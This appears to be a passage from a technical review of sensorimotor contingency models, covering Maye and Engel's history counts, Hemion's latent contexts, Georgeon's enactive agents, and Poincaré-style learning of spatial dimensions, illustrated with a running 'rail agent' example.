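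Angulo and Acevedo-Valle object that the slope $\partial s/\partial m$ holds the body constant. In the five equations, a motor command reaches the sensors only by moving the body, so it would have no effect on them if the body stayed fixed. This problem does not arise in the rail example, because the arm's length is both the motor variable and the part of the body that moves. For an agent that drives around, a command's effect depends on the agent's starting pose, which the agent may not know.

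### An agent that tells narrow bumps from wide ones

Buhrmann and colleagues tested their definitions on a simulated agent that slides along a circular track past a bump of height $h$, width $w$ and centre $c$:

$$e(p) = h\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(p-c)^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

A single sensor measures the distance from the agent to the surface directly in front of it. Two artificial neurons receive only the change in this reading and set the agent's velocity. The agent has to approach narrow bumps and move away from wide ones. Because the bumps vary in height and position, a single reading is not enough to tell the two apart. An evolutionary algorithm found a solution by repeatedly varying the network's settings and keeping the versions that did better.

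The sensorimotor environment here is the change in the reading at each position and velocity, which equals the slope of the bump multiplied by the velocity. The steepest slope is about $0.61\,h/w$, so doubling the bump's width halves the maximum signal. Moving right on the left flank has the same effect as moving left on the right flank. The researchers predicted from this symmetry that an agent with its motor signal reversed would still discriminate but would scan the other side of the peak, and they confirmed this.

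To analyse the habitat, they held the sensory input fixed and calculated where the network would settle. The network tended towards a velocity of about 0.6 in one direction or 0.2 in the other, never towards zero, so the agent can stay near a peak only by going back and forth. The agent approaches narrow and wide bumps in the same way. At a narrow bump, its first pass takes it far enough that it starts switching between the two velocities, and this uneven oscillation slowly brings it to the peak. At a wide bump, it settles into one of the velocities and moves away.

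The oscillation exists only while the agent and the bump affect each other. It is not stored in the network, which would settle down if its input stopped changing. Buhrmann and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the agent represents the contingencies it exploits. They suggest that mastery could consist in tendencies that experience has shaped, which would avoid Hutto's worry about stored knowledge.

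The simulation shows that a controller can exploit contingencies without predicting anything. But like the rail agent with only its light-seeking rule, this agent has no expectations that could turn out wrong. If the bump disappeared, the network would respond to the new input without registering anything unexpected. The simulation also doesn't show an agent learning, because the improvement took place across generations of networks.

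### Actions as matrices

Pak offers a simpler scheme that is closer to something a program could learn. The agent's current readings form a vector $\mathbf{s}$, each action $a$ is a matrix $A_a$, and acting multiplies one by the other:

$$\mathbf{s}_{t+1} = A_{a_t}\,\mathbf{s}_t$$

Pak uses "sensorimotor constraint" for the way a matrix changes the vector, and "sensorimotor habit" for a sequence of matrix multiplications in which the agent's current readings help select each matrix.

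Take a robot with four light sensors that face front, right, back and left and read 9, 2, 0 and 4. After a quarter turn to the left, the front sensor faces where the left one did, and so on round:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}9\\2\\0\\4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\9\\2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The robot could estimate this matrix by comparing its readings before and after many left turns, without knowing that it has turned or which way its sensors point. It could also work out the results of action sequences it hasn't tried. For example, applying the matrix four times gives back the original readings, so four left turns cancel out.

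Pak states two limits of the scheme. It assumes that only the agent's actions change its readings, and real sensors and motors are not linear. The first limit is severe. If someone switches on a lamp behind the robot, its readings change without any action on its part, and the scheme has no term for that. Even in a still room, a step forward can bring the robot near a lamp that a wall had hidden, and the new readings could not have been calculated from the four old ones.

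An observer who knows the constraints also can't tell from them alone which ones an animal uses. When a bee flies through an opening, the edges expand in its view, and both eyes see equal contrast. Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues flew bees down a corridor with vertical markers on its walls and varied the markers' spacing while controlling for contrast. The spacing determined how close the bees flew to each side, so the bees were using the movement of the edges. Similarly, according to Pak, humans, macaques and lemurs separate objects by the breaks in visual motion at their edges, while treeshrews and rats rely on texture.

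### Counting what followed what

Alexander Maye and Andreas Engel built a model in which the agent learns from its own history. They introduced it in 2011 in *A discrete computational model of sensorimotor contingencies for object perception*, with a simulated agent that came to follow objects and a real robot that learned to distinguish them. The model estimates how probable each observation is after an action, given what has recently happened:

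$$P(o_{t+1} \mid a_t, h_t), \qquad h_t = (o_t, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}, \ldots)$$

An agent can estimate the probability that observation $o$ will follow an action by counting. Each time it takes action $a$ after history $h$, it records what it observes next. Its estimate is the share of these cases in which $o$ followed.

Suppose the rail agent's base is at 4, the lamp is at 6, and the agent can't read the length of its arm. As the arm extends, the readings are 20, 50, 100, 50 and 20. If the agent uses only its present reading, it can't predict what extending the arm will do at 50, because the next reading is sometimes 100 and sometimes 20. If it also remembers the previous step, it can predict the next reading without knowing the arm's length. Extending the arm further will bring 100 if the reading has just risen from 20 to 50, and 20 if it has just fallen from 100 to 50.

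*Extending sensorimotor contingency theory*, a later paper on the same model, turns predictions into behaviour by attaching a utility to each contingency. The agent plans ahead and picks the actions it predicts will bring the most utility. In a simple environment, a robot with several senses learned to avoid unpleasant events and kept a rudimentary awareness of space even after it lost one sense completely.

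Maye, Trendafilov and colleagues, in *A visual attention mechanism for autonomous robots controlled by sensorimotor contingencies*, describe the robot, a wheeled Robotino in an arena of about one metre by two. Every half second it could choose to go forward, backward, left or right. An air-filled tube around its rim registered collisions but not where they happened. Utility combined acceleration, energy use and collisions, and was highest when the robot drove straight between the walls without touching them. The robot had no built-in reflexes, so it had to hit walls to learn about them. The data cover about 150,000 half-second periods, or some 20 hours of driving.

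Buhrmann and colleagues classify such a model as a partial description of the sensorimotor habitat, because the robot gathers its counts while behaving in its own particular way. Once a robot has learned to stay away from walls, it stops collecting evidence about them, so its estimates of what happens near walls are still based on its early, clumsy movements.

A more common objection is that stored histories grow too fast. With four actions and ten possible observations, there are 40 action-observation pairs, 1,600 sequences of two pairs and more than 100 million sequences of five. The robot's camera allows far more observations than that. The researchers reduced each image to 40 by 30 pixels and estimated how far each block of five by five pixels had shifted since the previous image, by up to three pixels in each direction. If the blocks don't overlap, there are 48 of them with 49 possible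 shifts each, which allows about $10^{81}$ patterns of motion for each pair of images.

The objection is right about rich sensors, though memory is the smaller problem. A program needs to store only the histories that have occurred, and the robot can have had at most 150,000 in 20 hours. The larger problem is that almost every history from a camera is new, so the robot has no earlier cases to count. Longer training alone won't fix this, so the agent needs some way to treat different histories as alike.

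Maye and colleagues propose that the robot ignore most of its camera image. For each direction of travel, they measured the mutual information between motion in each region of the image and a collision in the next half second, which is how much knowing the motion reduces uncertainty about the collision. When the robot drove forward, the informative regions were at the bottom centre and the lower sides of the image. Some regions were informative even when it drove backward, away from everything the camera could see, because the view in front can indicate the distance to an obstacle behind. The robot could therefore attend to different parts of the image depending on where it is about to go.

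The researchers computed these attention maps afterwards from recorded video, so they haven't yet shown that a robot drives better with them. Estimating mutual information by counting also tends to overestimate it for signals that take many different values, so part of the pattern could arise because nearby floor produces more varied motion than distant wall.

### Grouping what the agent can reach

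An agent can't tell from counting histories that anything outside it has changed. In *Discovering Latent States for Model Learning*, the roboticist Nikolas Hemion describes a way for it to discover such changes itself. The method starts from sensorimotor states, each a motor state paired with a sensor reading, and determines which of these states the agent can get between by moving.

The base of the rail agent is again at 4, and the lamp occasionally jumps between 6 and 7. With the lamp at 7, the agent can get from (1, 20), an arm length of 1 and a reading of 20, to (2, 50) by extending its arm. The change from (1, 20) to (1, 50) happens only when the lamp jumps to 6. If jumps are rare, the ten possible states fall into two groups of five, with frequent transitions within each group and few between them. Each group corresponds to one position of the lamp, although the agent has no concept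 of a lamp. The similarity of two states doesn't show whether they belong to the same group, since (1, 20) is grouped with (2, 50) but not with (0, 20).

Hemion's program finds such groups in the following steps:

1. The agent moves at random, and the program replaces its continuous readings with a limited number of typical sensorimotor states.
2. The program records which state follows which, leaves out repetitions, and calculates the probability $T_{ij}$ that state $j$ comes after state $i$.
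3. It looks for a division of the states into $k$ groups $\mathcal{X}_1, \ldots, \mathcal{X}_k$ that makes the total probability of crossing from one group to another as small as possible:

$$\min \sum_{n=1}^{k}\ \sum_{i \in \mathcal{X}_n,\; j \notin \mathcal{X}_n} T_{ij}$$

4. To find an approximate answer, it takes the $k$ leading eigenvectors of the matrix $T$ and uses them as coordinates. States that often follow one another land close together in this new space, where a standard clustering method can separate them.
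5. The agent can then train a separate predictive model for each group and check which model is currently predicting well.

Hemion tested this on a simulated robot similar to Laflaquière and colleagues', with a turning distance sensor and a movable wall. The wall moved with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so it stood still for about ten steps on average. When the wall had five possible positions, the program recovered all five. When its position could vary continuously, the states lined up along a curve in the new space, in order of the wall's distance from the robot. The program had thus learned that its surroundings could vary along one dimension, without being given that information.

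When the wall could also rotate, the same sensorimotor state occurred with different positions of the wall, so the program sometimes joined parts of different groups. This can happen on the rail too. With the arm at 3, the reading is 50 whether the lamp is at 6 or at 8, so (3, 50) belongs to both groups and links them. Hemion solved this by grouping transitions instead of states. If the agent arrives at (3, 50) from (2, 100), the lamp is at 6, and if it arrives from (2, 20), the lamp is at 8. With this change, the program separated all six arrangements of the wall. In such cases the agent has to move to recognise its situation, but it can still recognise a context without moving if it is in a state that occurs only in that context.

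Hemion set the number of groups by hand in all these runs. The approach also needs a world that changes slowly compared with the agent's own movements. If the lamp jumped at every step, transitions between the groups would be as common as transitions within them, and the method could not separate the groups.

Hemion argues that an agent must develop a world model, and uses contingencies to determine what that model should contain rather than to replace it. The hidden context is a compact label for the situations that make a difference to the agent, such as a certain object being in front of it, rather than the state of the whole universe. It serves the same purpose as the rail agent's record of which table currently applies, but Hemion's agent finds the alternatives for itself.

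### Intended and enacted interactions

The schema mechanism in Gary Drescher's 1991 book *Made-Up Minds* is a forerunner of this work. It draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how infants learn. A schema predicts that if certain conditions hold and the agent takes a certain action, a certain result will follow. The program looks for results that are more common after an action than without it, and then for conditions that make them more reliable. If a schema works only some of the time and nothing the agent senses explains when, the program creates an item to stand for the missing condition. Hemion's hidden contexts play a similar role.

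The computer scientist Olivier Georgeon also builds on Piaget but does not treat observations and actions as separate. His smallest unit is an interaction, such as "move forward and succeed" or "move forward and bump". Georgeon and David Aha named this approach *radical interactionism* in 2013. On this view, an agent knows only interactions and must construct any knowledge of objects or places from them.

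Hadfi (2018), in *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, sets out Georgeon's formal version, the enactive Markov decision process. It has a set of environment states $w$, a set of primitive interactions $I$, and two probability distributions. The agent chooses an intended interaction $i$, and the environment returns an enacted interaction $e$, which also belongs to $I$:

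$$q(w' \mid w, i), \qquad p(e \mid w, i)$$

The first gives the next state of the environment, and the second gives the interaction $e$ that the agent finds it has carried out. If $e$ equals the intended interaction $i$, the attempt succeeded. If the agent intends to move forward and the result is "bump", the attempt failed. The designer also gives each interaction a fixed value for the agent.

Hadfi divides the learning process into seven phases. The agent starts with a context of recent interactions (preparation). It recalls stored sequences that begin with something in that context (activation) and treats what comes next in each sequence as a proposal (proposition). It weighs the proposals by value and probability, picks one (selection), and tries it (enaction). It then stores or strengthens the pair formed by the previous interaction and the one it has just enacted (learning), and updates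 the context (construction). A stored pair can become part of a longer sequence.

In one example, an agent is in a corridor of two squares with a wall at each end. It starts on the left square, facing right. Moving forward is worth 10, bumping −10 and turning round 0. Under a simplified selection rule, the agent tries to move forward unless a stored pair indicates that it will bump, and then it turns round instead.

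| Step | Previous interaction | Pair it recalls | Intends | Enacts | Value | Pair it stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | forward | forward | 10 | none |
| 2 | forward | none | forward | bump | −10 | ⟨forward, bump⟩ |
| 3 | bump | none | forward | bump | −10 | ⟨bump, bump⟩ |
| 4 | bump | ⟨bump, bump⟩ | turn | turn | 0 | ⟨bump, turn⟩ |
| 5 | turn | none | forward | forward | 10 | ⟨turn, forward⟩ |
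| 6 | forward | ⟨forward, bump⟩ | turn | turn | 0 | ⟨forward, turn⟩ |

At the seventh step the agent recalls ⟨turn, forward⟩ and moves forward again. From then on it alternates between turning and moving forward without ever bumping, though it has no representation of the two squares.

In a corridor of three squares, pairs of interactions are not enough to predict what happens next, because "forward" is sometimes followed by another successful move and sometimes by a bump. The agent has to chain interactions into longer sequences. It can move forward once more after ⟨turn, forward⟩ but not after ⟨forward, forward⟩, so it can use the sequence to predict what it would otherwise have to learn from its position.

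Georgeon and Sakellariou, in *Designing Environment-Agnostic Agents*, ran a richer version. Their agent could move forward, turn left or right, and touch the square ahead or on either side. Each of these six actions returned a single bit, giving twelve primitive interactions. Moving forward had a value of 10, bumping −10, touching an empty square −1 and touching a wall 0. In one run on a winding path, the agent had learned to deal with a corner by about step 116. It touched the wall on its left, the wall ahead and the empty square on its right, then turned right and moved forward. This sequence had a value of 9, the sum of the values of its interactions.

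The program does not mark touching as perception. The agent learned to use it that way because touching has a small negative value and can prevent a bump, which has a much larger one. This is good evidence that a division between perceiving and acting can emerge from learning. It is weaker evidence that the agent learns without relying on the designer's knowledge, because the designer chose the interactions and their values. For instance, turning towards a wall had a value of −5 and turning towards an empty square had a value of 0, which directly rewarded the agent for turning the right way. Georgeon and Sakellariou acknowledge that interesting behaviour depends on matching the values to the environment.

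The same agent had trouble in open spaces, where its sequences didn't capture the layout. The next agent had two simple eyes and received a reward when a target appeared or came closer. In one run, it learned to walk past the target until it vanished from view, make a U-turn and line up with it. In another, it approached in a staircase pattern. Neither strategy required the agent to know where the target was, and an agent of this kind gave up the pursuit when a wall hid the target. Georgeon's later robots have a spatial memory to deal with this problem.

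Hadfi compared an enactive agent with a Q-learning agent in a small maze with obstacles, where 20 pieces of food appeared every 200 steps. When the enactive agent could chain only two interactions, it gathered 50 to 60 pieces, while a Q-learner with a similarly limited view gathered about 20. The enactive agent did worse when allowed longer sequences, because these took a long time to carry out and evaluate, and it got stuck in poor areas. With four primitive interactions, there are about a trillion possible sequences of length 20. Making half of the agent's choices random helped by interrupting the long sequences.

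The comparison is weak evidence about which method is better at finding food. The enactive agent was rewarded for moving forward, whether or not it found anything, and picked up food on the way, while the Q-learner pursued food within a restricted range. The result does show that histories can grow too fast even with very simple sensors.

### Rewriting the enactive process as a POMDP

Georgeon and Sakellariou contrast their approach with POMDPs, which they say require the designer to define the possible hidden states in advance. But the enactive process has a set of hidden states too, and it can be turned into a POMDP in a few lines. Let the actions be the intended interactions and the observations be the enacted ones. Since a standard POMDP ties the observation to the state after the action, let each new state consist of a world state together with the latest enacted interaction:

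$$T\big((w,e),\,i,\,(w',e')\big) = q(w' \mid w,i)\;p(e' \mid w,i)$$

$$O\big((w',e'),\,i,\,o\big) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } o = e'\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If $r(e')$ is the value of an enacted interaction, the expected reward for intending $i$ in world state $w$ is $\sum_{e'} p(e' \mid w,i)\,r(e')$. The problem can thus be expressed in terms of world states and rewards without loss. For example, the two-square corridor has four world states, one for each combination of square and direction.

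So the enactive decision process doesn't define a new kind of problem, even though its cycle starts with the agent's experiment instead of an observation. A POMDP agent alternates between the same two events. The rewriting doesn't change how the agent learns. The states $w$ and the distributions $q$ and $p$ describe the corridor from the outside, and Georgeon's agent stores none of them, whereas the belief update of Kaelbling and colleagues needs all three. Georgeon and Sakellariou's criticism is therefore fair when applied to that solution method, but not to the POMDP as a description. Other methods also act in a POMDP without being given its hidden states. Predictive state representations, for example, use predictions of future observations as the state.

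The learning methods differ mainly in what they keep from the agent's experience:

| Method | Takes in | Stores | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| History counts (Maye and Engel) | actions, observations and a utility | how often each observation followed an action after a given history | predictions, and the action with the most expected utility |
| Grouping by reachability (Hemion) | motor states and readings during random movement | transition probabilities and groups of states | a hidden context, for use in prediction |
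| Enactive learning (Georgeon and Sakellariou) | enacted interactions, each with a fixed value | chains of interactions | the next interaction to attempt |

Only Hemion's method gives the agent an explicit label for what has changed outside it. As soon as the agent recognises a situation, the label lets it reuse everything it has learned about that situation, whereas an agent that stores sequences must have met a similar sequence before. Unlike the other two programs, though, Hemion's doesn't choose actions. His method would combine naturally with Maye and Engel's, since a context label could replace a long history in their counts.

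### Habits, and contingencies learned from images

Another family of models records an agent's actions and makes the agent likely to repeat them. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (Woolford and Egbert, 2022) describes an earlier example, the Iterant Deformable Sensorimotor Medium, which maps each sensorimotor state to a change in motor state. As the robot moves, it leaves a trace in this map, and when it later comes near the same state, it tends to repeat what it did there. Each repetition strengthens the trace, so the habit sustains itself.

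Their own model links several such maps into a network in which one map at a time controls the robot. They compare it to bouncing a basketball, where pushing the ball down, getting ready for it and receiving it each set up the next movement. Each map stores past movements that led from its starting conditions to its end conditions, and the model strengthens or weakens them according to how well they support the whole network. By mixing random movement with repetition, a single robot learned to tell objects apart, a task that earlier researchers had solved by artificial evolution.

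Woolford and Egbert want the standard of success to come from the agent's own activity instead of an outside score. They succeed only in part. The robot has no separate measure of fitness, but the researchers supplied the network of coordinations it tries to preserve, so they still decided what would count as doing well. Unlike the counting and grouping methods, the models also do not make predictions. A habit records what to do next in a familiar state, but not what would follow from a different action.

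In a classic experiment by the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier, a ribbon ties an infant's limb to a mobile overhead, so that the mobile moves when the limb does. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) simulates this experiment. The model is based on the view that infants first tell their bodies from their surroundings by detecting such contingencies, and only then learn to control their bodies. The learner has to find out which of its movements moves the mobile. Because there are few movements and only one effect, there are far fewer possible histories of actions and outcomes than with camera input.

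In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) describe a system that learns directly from high-dimensional observations. It compresses each observation $o_t$ into a shorter vector $z_t$ and learns to predict the next vector from the current one and the action. With this task alone, the system could make perfect but useless predictions by giving every observation the same vector. Ivashkov et al. therefore add a second task, inverse dynamics, in which the system has to recover the action $a_t$ from $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$. This is impossible if the vectors are identical, so the system has to keep whatever in the observation shows the effect of its actions. It learns from recorded sequences without reward, and adding inverse dynamics is enough to keep training stable without the more complicated safeguards that similar systems use.

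This is a plausible solution to the problem of rich sensors, because two images that differ only in irrelevant detail can receive nearly the same vector, so what the system has learned from one applies to the other. It also puts contingencies inside a world model, and replaces Maye and Engel's list of histories with a learned internal state.

Learning to recover actions doesn't teach an agent everything it should notice. Rafiee and Sutton discuss a system that has learned the order in which traffic lights change. It can predict the next colour but doesn't know how the sequence could be altered, so in their view it only tracks a regularity. The inverse-dynamics task creates the opposite risk, because a system that kept only what the task requires could discard information it needs. A pedestrian's movements don't affect the colour of the light, so the colour doesn't help recover those movements,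 but the pedestrian needs to know it before crossing.

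## Recovering space from movement

Hemion's program learned that its surroundings could vary along one dimension, but not that this dimension was distance. It would also have found one dimension of change if it had been given a light sensor and a lamp that slowly dimmed and brightened. To learn about space, an agent has to separate changes of place from all other changes, and its readings don't show which are which.

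In 1895 the mathematician Henri Poincaré proposed that an agent can tell displacements from other changes by moving. Suppose a red ball moves one metre away from you. Its image on your retina shrinks, but you can get the old image back by walking one metre after it. If the ball turns blue instead, you can't bring the red back by moving. For Poincaré, a displacement is a compensable change, meaning a sensory change that happens without any motor command and that the agent can cancel by moving. To apply this test, an agent needs to remember what it sensed before and try out movements, but it needs no prior idea of space.

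### Undoing a change on the rail

On the rail, the sensor reads $s = f(x - b - m)$. If the lamp moves by $d$, the agent can restore the reading by extending its arm by the same amount, $m \to m + d$:

$$f\big((x+d) - b - (m+d)\big) = f(x - b - m)$$

The required movement does not depend on $f$. It is the same for a brighter lamp or a row of three lamps that move together, so the agent can learn it with one lamp and use it with another.

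Restoring a single reading doesn't prove that anything moved, though. Suppose the base is at 4, the lamp is at 7, and the lamp's brightness is halved. The readings for arm lengths 0 to 4 drop from 10, 20, 50, 100 and 50 to 5, 10, 25, 50 and 25. An agent at $m=2$ can get its old reading of 50 back by extending its arm by one unit, just as if the lamp had moved. It can tell the two cases apart by trying other starting arm lengths. From $m=1$ it has to extend the arm by about 0.8 to get back to 20, and from $m=3$ it can't get back to 100 at all. After a real displacement of one unit, the same extension would work from every arm length, as long as the arm can reach. Extra sensors also help, because a chance match in all of them is much less likely.

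### Counting dimensions

Poincaré's test also gives an agent a way to count the dimensions of space. In *Is there something out there?*, David Philipona, Kevin O'Regan and Jean-Pierre Nadal (2003) turned it into a procedure. If the sensory state is $S = \varphi(M,E)$, a small sensory change is the sum of a part due to the body and a part due to the environment:

$$dS = \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial M}\,dM + \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial E}\,dE$$

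The agent first moves while the environment stays still, and the resulting sensory changes fill a space of $p$ dimensions. Then it keeps still while the environment changes, which gives $e$ dimensions. When both change together, the sensory changes fill $b$ dimensions. (These letters count dimensions and have nothing to do with positions on the rail.) If body and environment had entirely different effects, $b$ would equal $p + e$. Any effect that both can produce makes $b$ smaller, because it appears in the first two counts but adds only one dimension to the third. The number of dimensions they share is therefore

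$$d = p + e - b$$

The shared changes are the compensable ones, because the agent can cancel whatever it can also produce.

Suppose the rail agent has several light sensors at the end of its arm, and the lamp can change both its position and its brightness. The arm gives one dimension of sensory change, the lamp gives two, and the two together give only two, so $d = 1 + 2 - 2 = 1$. If the agent can also widen or narrow a shutter in front of its sensors, it can cancel a change in brightness, so $d = 2 + 2 - 2 = 2$ and brightness counts as a second dimension of space by this test.

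Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal tried the procedure on three simulated organisms. The Neurorobotics Project's *Source code for sensorimotor_dependencies.organisms* reproduces them. The first has an arm with two eyes, each with 20 light sensors, and faces three lights. Each eye has three position and three orientation coordinates, so $p$ should be 12, and three lights in three dimensions should give $e = 9$. A rigid body can move in six independent ways (three translations and three rotations), so a correct procedure should find $b = 15$ and $d = 6$. The second organism has four eyes, with pupils that adjust by reflex, and faces five lights of varying brightness. The third controls its own pupils, which should add one dimension, as the shutter does on the rail.

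The count is sensitive to numerical error. The Neurorobotics Project got $10 + 5 - 11 = 4$ instead of 6 in its example run for the first organism, using random changes of around $10^{-8}$. Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues admit in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors* that their earlier method needed unrealistic accuracy, and present a more stable one. They tested it on the head of a simulated rat with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. The program received 300 scrambled inputs and sent 300 scrambled outputs, with no information about which belonged to what. It found 14 dimensions for the body, 27 for the nine lights around it and 35 for both, so the count was $14 + 27 - 35 = 6$. It also found six motor commands that produce the shared changes. These moved the whole head rigidly, whereas random commands also made the rat roll its eyes and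 blink.

These calculations treat the relation between movement and sensation as a straight line, which holds only for tiny movements. Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, simulated a head that could only rotate, with three lights on a sphere around it. The correct count was $9 + 6 - 12 = 3$, one dimension for each rotation of the head. The straight-line method did well when movements were at most a millionth of a degree and got steadily worse as they grew. This is a serious limitation for a robot, because no motor can reliably make movements that small. A standard method for curved data was no better, and never got the count for the body right. Laflaquière and colleagues blame the data, which spread much further in some directions than in others, and suggest that the agent explore differently to spread them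 more evenly.

### Functions that recur in every scene

Counting dimensions doesn't show how one large movement relates to another. In Terekhov and O'Regan's *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016), the agent learns displacements of any size by matching what it senses before and after a change.

Give the rail agent a second light sensor, one unit ahead of the first. Suppose also that it reads its arm length through a muscle signal $q = m^2$, so equal extensions of the arm don't produce equal changes in the signal. With the base at 4, its pairs of readings are:

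| Muscle signal $q$ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp at 6 | 20, 50 | 50, 100 | 100, 50 | 50, 20 | 20, 10 |
| Lamp at 7 | 10, 20 | 20, 50 | 50, 100 | 100, 50 | 50, 20 |

The agent looks for pairs that occur in both rows. What it sensed at 0 before the move now appears at 1, and in the same way 1 goes to 4, 4 to 9 and 9 to 16. Terekhov and O'Regan call these matches a function $\varphi$ (not the sensory law in the dimension count). Any other lamp that moved by one unit would give the same function, although all the readings would be different. Applying the function twice takes 0 to 4, 1 to 9 and 4 to 16, which is the function for a displacement of two units. If the lamp at 6 dims to half its brightness instead of moving, the agent finds no matches.

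The agent can thus use the functions in place of displacements, without measuring distance. It can recognise that two objects have moved by the same amount and, by combining functions, that two routes lead to the same place.

Terekhov and O'Regan tested this on a simulated agent with a tray-shaped body and a small retina of nine light sensors that slides about inside it. Eight other sensors measure the retina's position in a distorted form. The agent scanned a scene of 200 lights, jumped to a new place, scanned again and recorded the matches. Repeating this gave it 8,281 functions. After learning the function for a displacement from a circle of lights, it could apply the same function to a square, a triangle or a star. It could also distinguish its own jumps from a stretching of the scene by checking whether any of its functions explained the new readings. In pilot runs, changes that deformed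 the scene produced less than 3% of the matches that a rigid displacement did, so the agent could discard them by counting matches.

The method is more a demonstration than a practical way to learn. Each function required a full scan of 40,401 retina positions before and after the jump, and real scenes rarely stay still for that long. Terekhov and O'Regan also assume that the agent has enough memory and computing power.

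### Making equal steps equal

The arm extends by one unit whether the muscle signal rises by 1, from 0 to 1, or by 7, from 9 to 16. To use its motor signals as a map, an agent has to correct this distortion. *Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) shows how it can.

The agent is a simulated arm with four joints, moving in a plane, with a six-sensor eye at its tip. Three numbers fix the eye's position and orientation, so the arm can hold the eye in the same place with many different postures. The first step is to group motor states into "points of view", each containing the states that always give the same sensation, whatever the environment. In the second step, an object made of ten lights moves about, and the agent looks for a posture that restores its earlier sensation. It found one for 648 positions of the object, and in all of these postures the eye kept its original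 orientation. The object never rotated, so the agent had no rotations to compensate for and did not treat turning the eye as a displacement.

The points of view formed a two-dimensional surface with the right neighbours next to each other, but the surface was rolled into a tube. To flatten it, the agent compensates for the same displacement from many starting points. These movements must all be equally long, so the agent replaces their lengths with the average. On the rail, the four steps for a one-unit displacement have lengths 1, 3, 5 and 7 in the muscle signal, so each gets length 4. The steps for two units have lengths 4, 8 and 12, so each gets length 8. The five arm lengths then lie at 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, evenly spaced as they should be.

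In two dimensions the averages don't fit together as neatly, so the researchers repeated the averaging ten times, fitting the points of view back into a plane each time. When the agent planned a shortest path for its eye, the path was curved in real space before this correction and nearly straight afterwards.

This is good evidence that the sensorimotor data contain the structure of space, but weaker evidence that an agent can extract it. To save computing time, the program calculated compensating postures from the arm's true geometry and the object's true displacement, neither of which a naive agent would know.

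### A network that only predicts

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, remove these shortcuts. They start from the same general law as *Grounding Perception*, $s = \phi_\varepsilon(m)$, where the agent never observes the environment's state $\varepsilon$. They ask whether a neural network that learns to predict sensations will organise its motor states spatially without being explicitly trained to do so.

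The network has two parts. An encoder turns a motor state $m_t$ into a short list of numbers $h_t$ (three in the main experiments), and the same encoder turns the next motor state $m_{t+1}$ into $h_{t+1}$. A predictor then takes $h_t$, $h_{t+1}$ and the present sensation $s_t$, and outputs a guess $\tilde s_{t+1}$ at the next sensation. Training reduces the average squared error over $K$ transitions:

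$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\tilde s^{(k)}_{t+1} - s^{(k)}_{t+1}\right|^2$$

This formula does not reward any particular arrangement of the codes $h$. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz expected a spatial arrangement to emerge because it should make prediction easier. With a lamp at 6, the two-sensor rail agent's readings change from (20, 50) to (50, 100) when its muscle signal goes from 0 to 1. With a lamp at 9, its readings change in the same way when the signal goes from 9 to 16. If the encoder represents both movements as the same step, the predictor can apply what it learns from one to the other.

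To test this, they varied what the agent could experience. In the MEM regime (motor, environment, motor), the environment moves between the two sensations of each transition, so the agent can't work out what its movement did. In MM (motor, motor), the environment never moves. In MME (motor, motor, environment), it stays still during each transition and moves afterwards. MM should reveal which motor states put the sensor in the same or nearby places. Only MME should also reveal which movements are equally long, because in that regime the agent meets the same sensations from different postures.

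They measured success by comparing the codes with the sensor's true position $r$ relative to the agent's base, which the network never received. The first measure is large if motor states that put the sensor in nearly the same place have very different codes:

$$D_{topo} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{|h_i-h_j|}{\max_{k,l}|h_k-h_l|}\,\exp\!\left(-50\,\frac{|r_i-r_j|}{\max_{k,l}|r_k-r_l|}\right)$$

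For the second, they first fit the codes to the true positions as well as they can by stretching, shearing, rotating and shifting them. With $h^{(r)}$ for the fitted codes, the measure is the average error in the distances that remains:

$$D_{metric} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\Big|\,|h^{(r)}_i-h^{(r)}_j|-|r_i-r_j|\,\Big|}{\max_{k,l}|r_k-r_l|}$$

On the rail, $D_{metric}$ is 0 for the evenly spaced codes 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16. It is about 0.11 for the raw muscle signal, which has the right order but the wrong spacing, and about 0.29 for codes in a scrambled order, such as 2, 0, 4, 1 and 3.

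The first simulated world was a grid of 10 by 10 squares that wraps round at the edges. The agent's sensor could reach 25 squares around its base, and five different motor states led to each square. Over 50 runs, the three regimes compared as follows:

| Regime | Prediction error | $D_{topo}$ | $D_{metric}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEM | high | high | high |
| MM | low | low | intermediate |
| MME | low | low | very low |

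MM and MME led to equally good predictions but different codes, so accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a regular map. What the agent experiences during training also matters. The values of $D_{topo}$ are weaker evidence of a regular map than they seem. In this grid, the exponential weight for two adjacent squares is only about 0.0001, so the measure mostly checks whether the five motor states for one square have the same code, and it would barely change if neighbouring squares were scattered. Plots of the codes are better evidence, and they show neighbouring squares next to each other in MM and MME.

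The second world was a room with 16 objects, where a three-segment arm carried a camera of 16 by 16 pixels. The network received each picture as a list of 768 numbers, with no information about which pixels were neighbours. The results were similar, with two differences. In MEM, the codes still captured some of the layout, because the camera never records the far left of the room when the arm reaches to the right, and the network could learn from what each posture tends to show. In MM, the codes were sometimes twisted, because two places in a room can look alike. The same ambiguity arises on the rail with a single sensor, where arm lengths 2 and 4 both give a reading of 50 with the lamp at 7. When the lamp moves to 6, they give 100 and 20, which distinguishes the two lengths. In MME, the room's movement resolved such cases in the same way.

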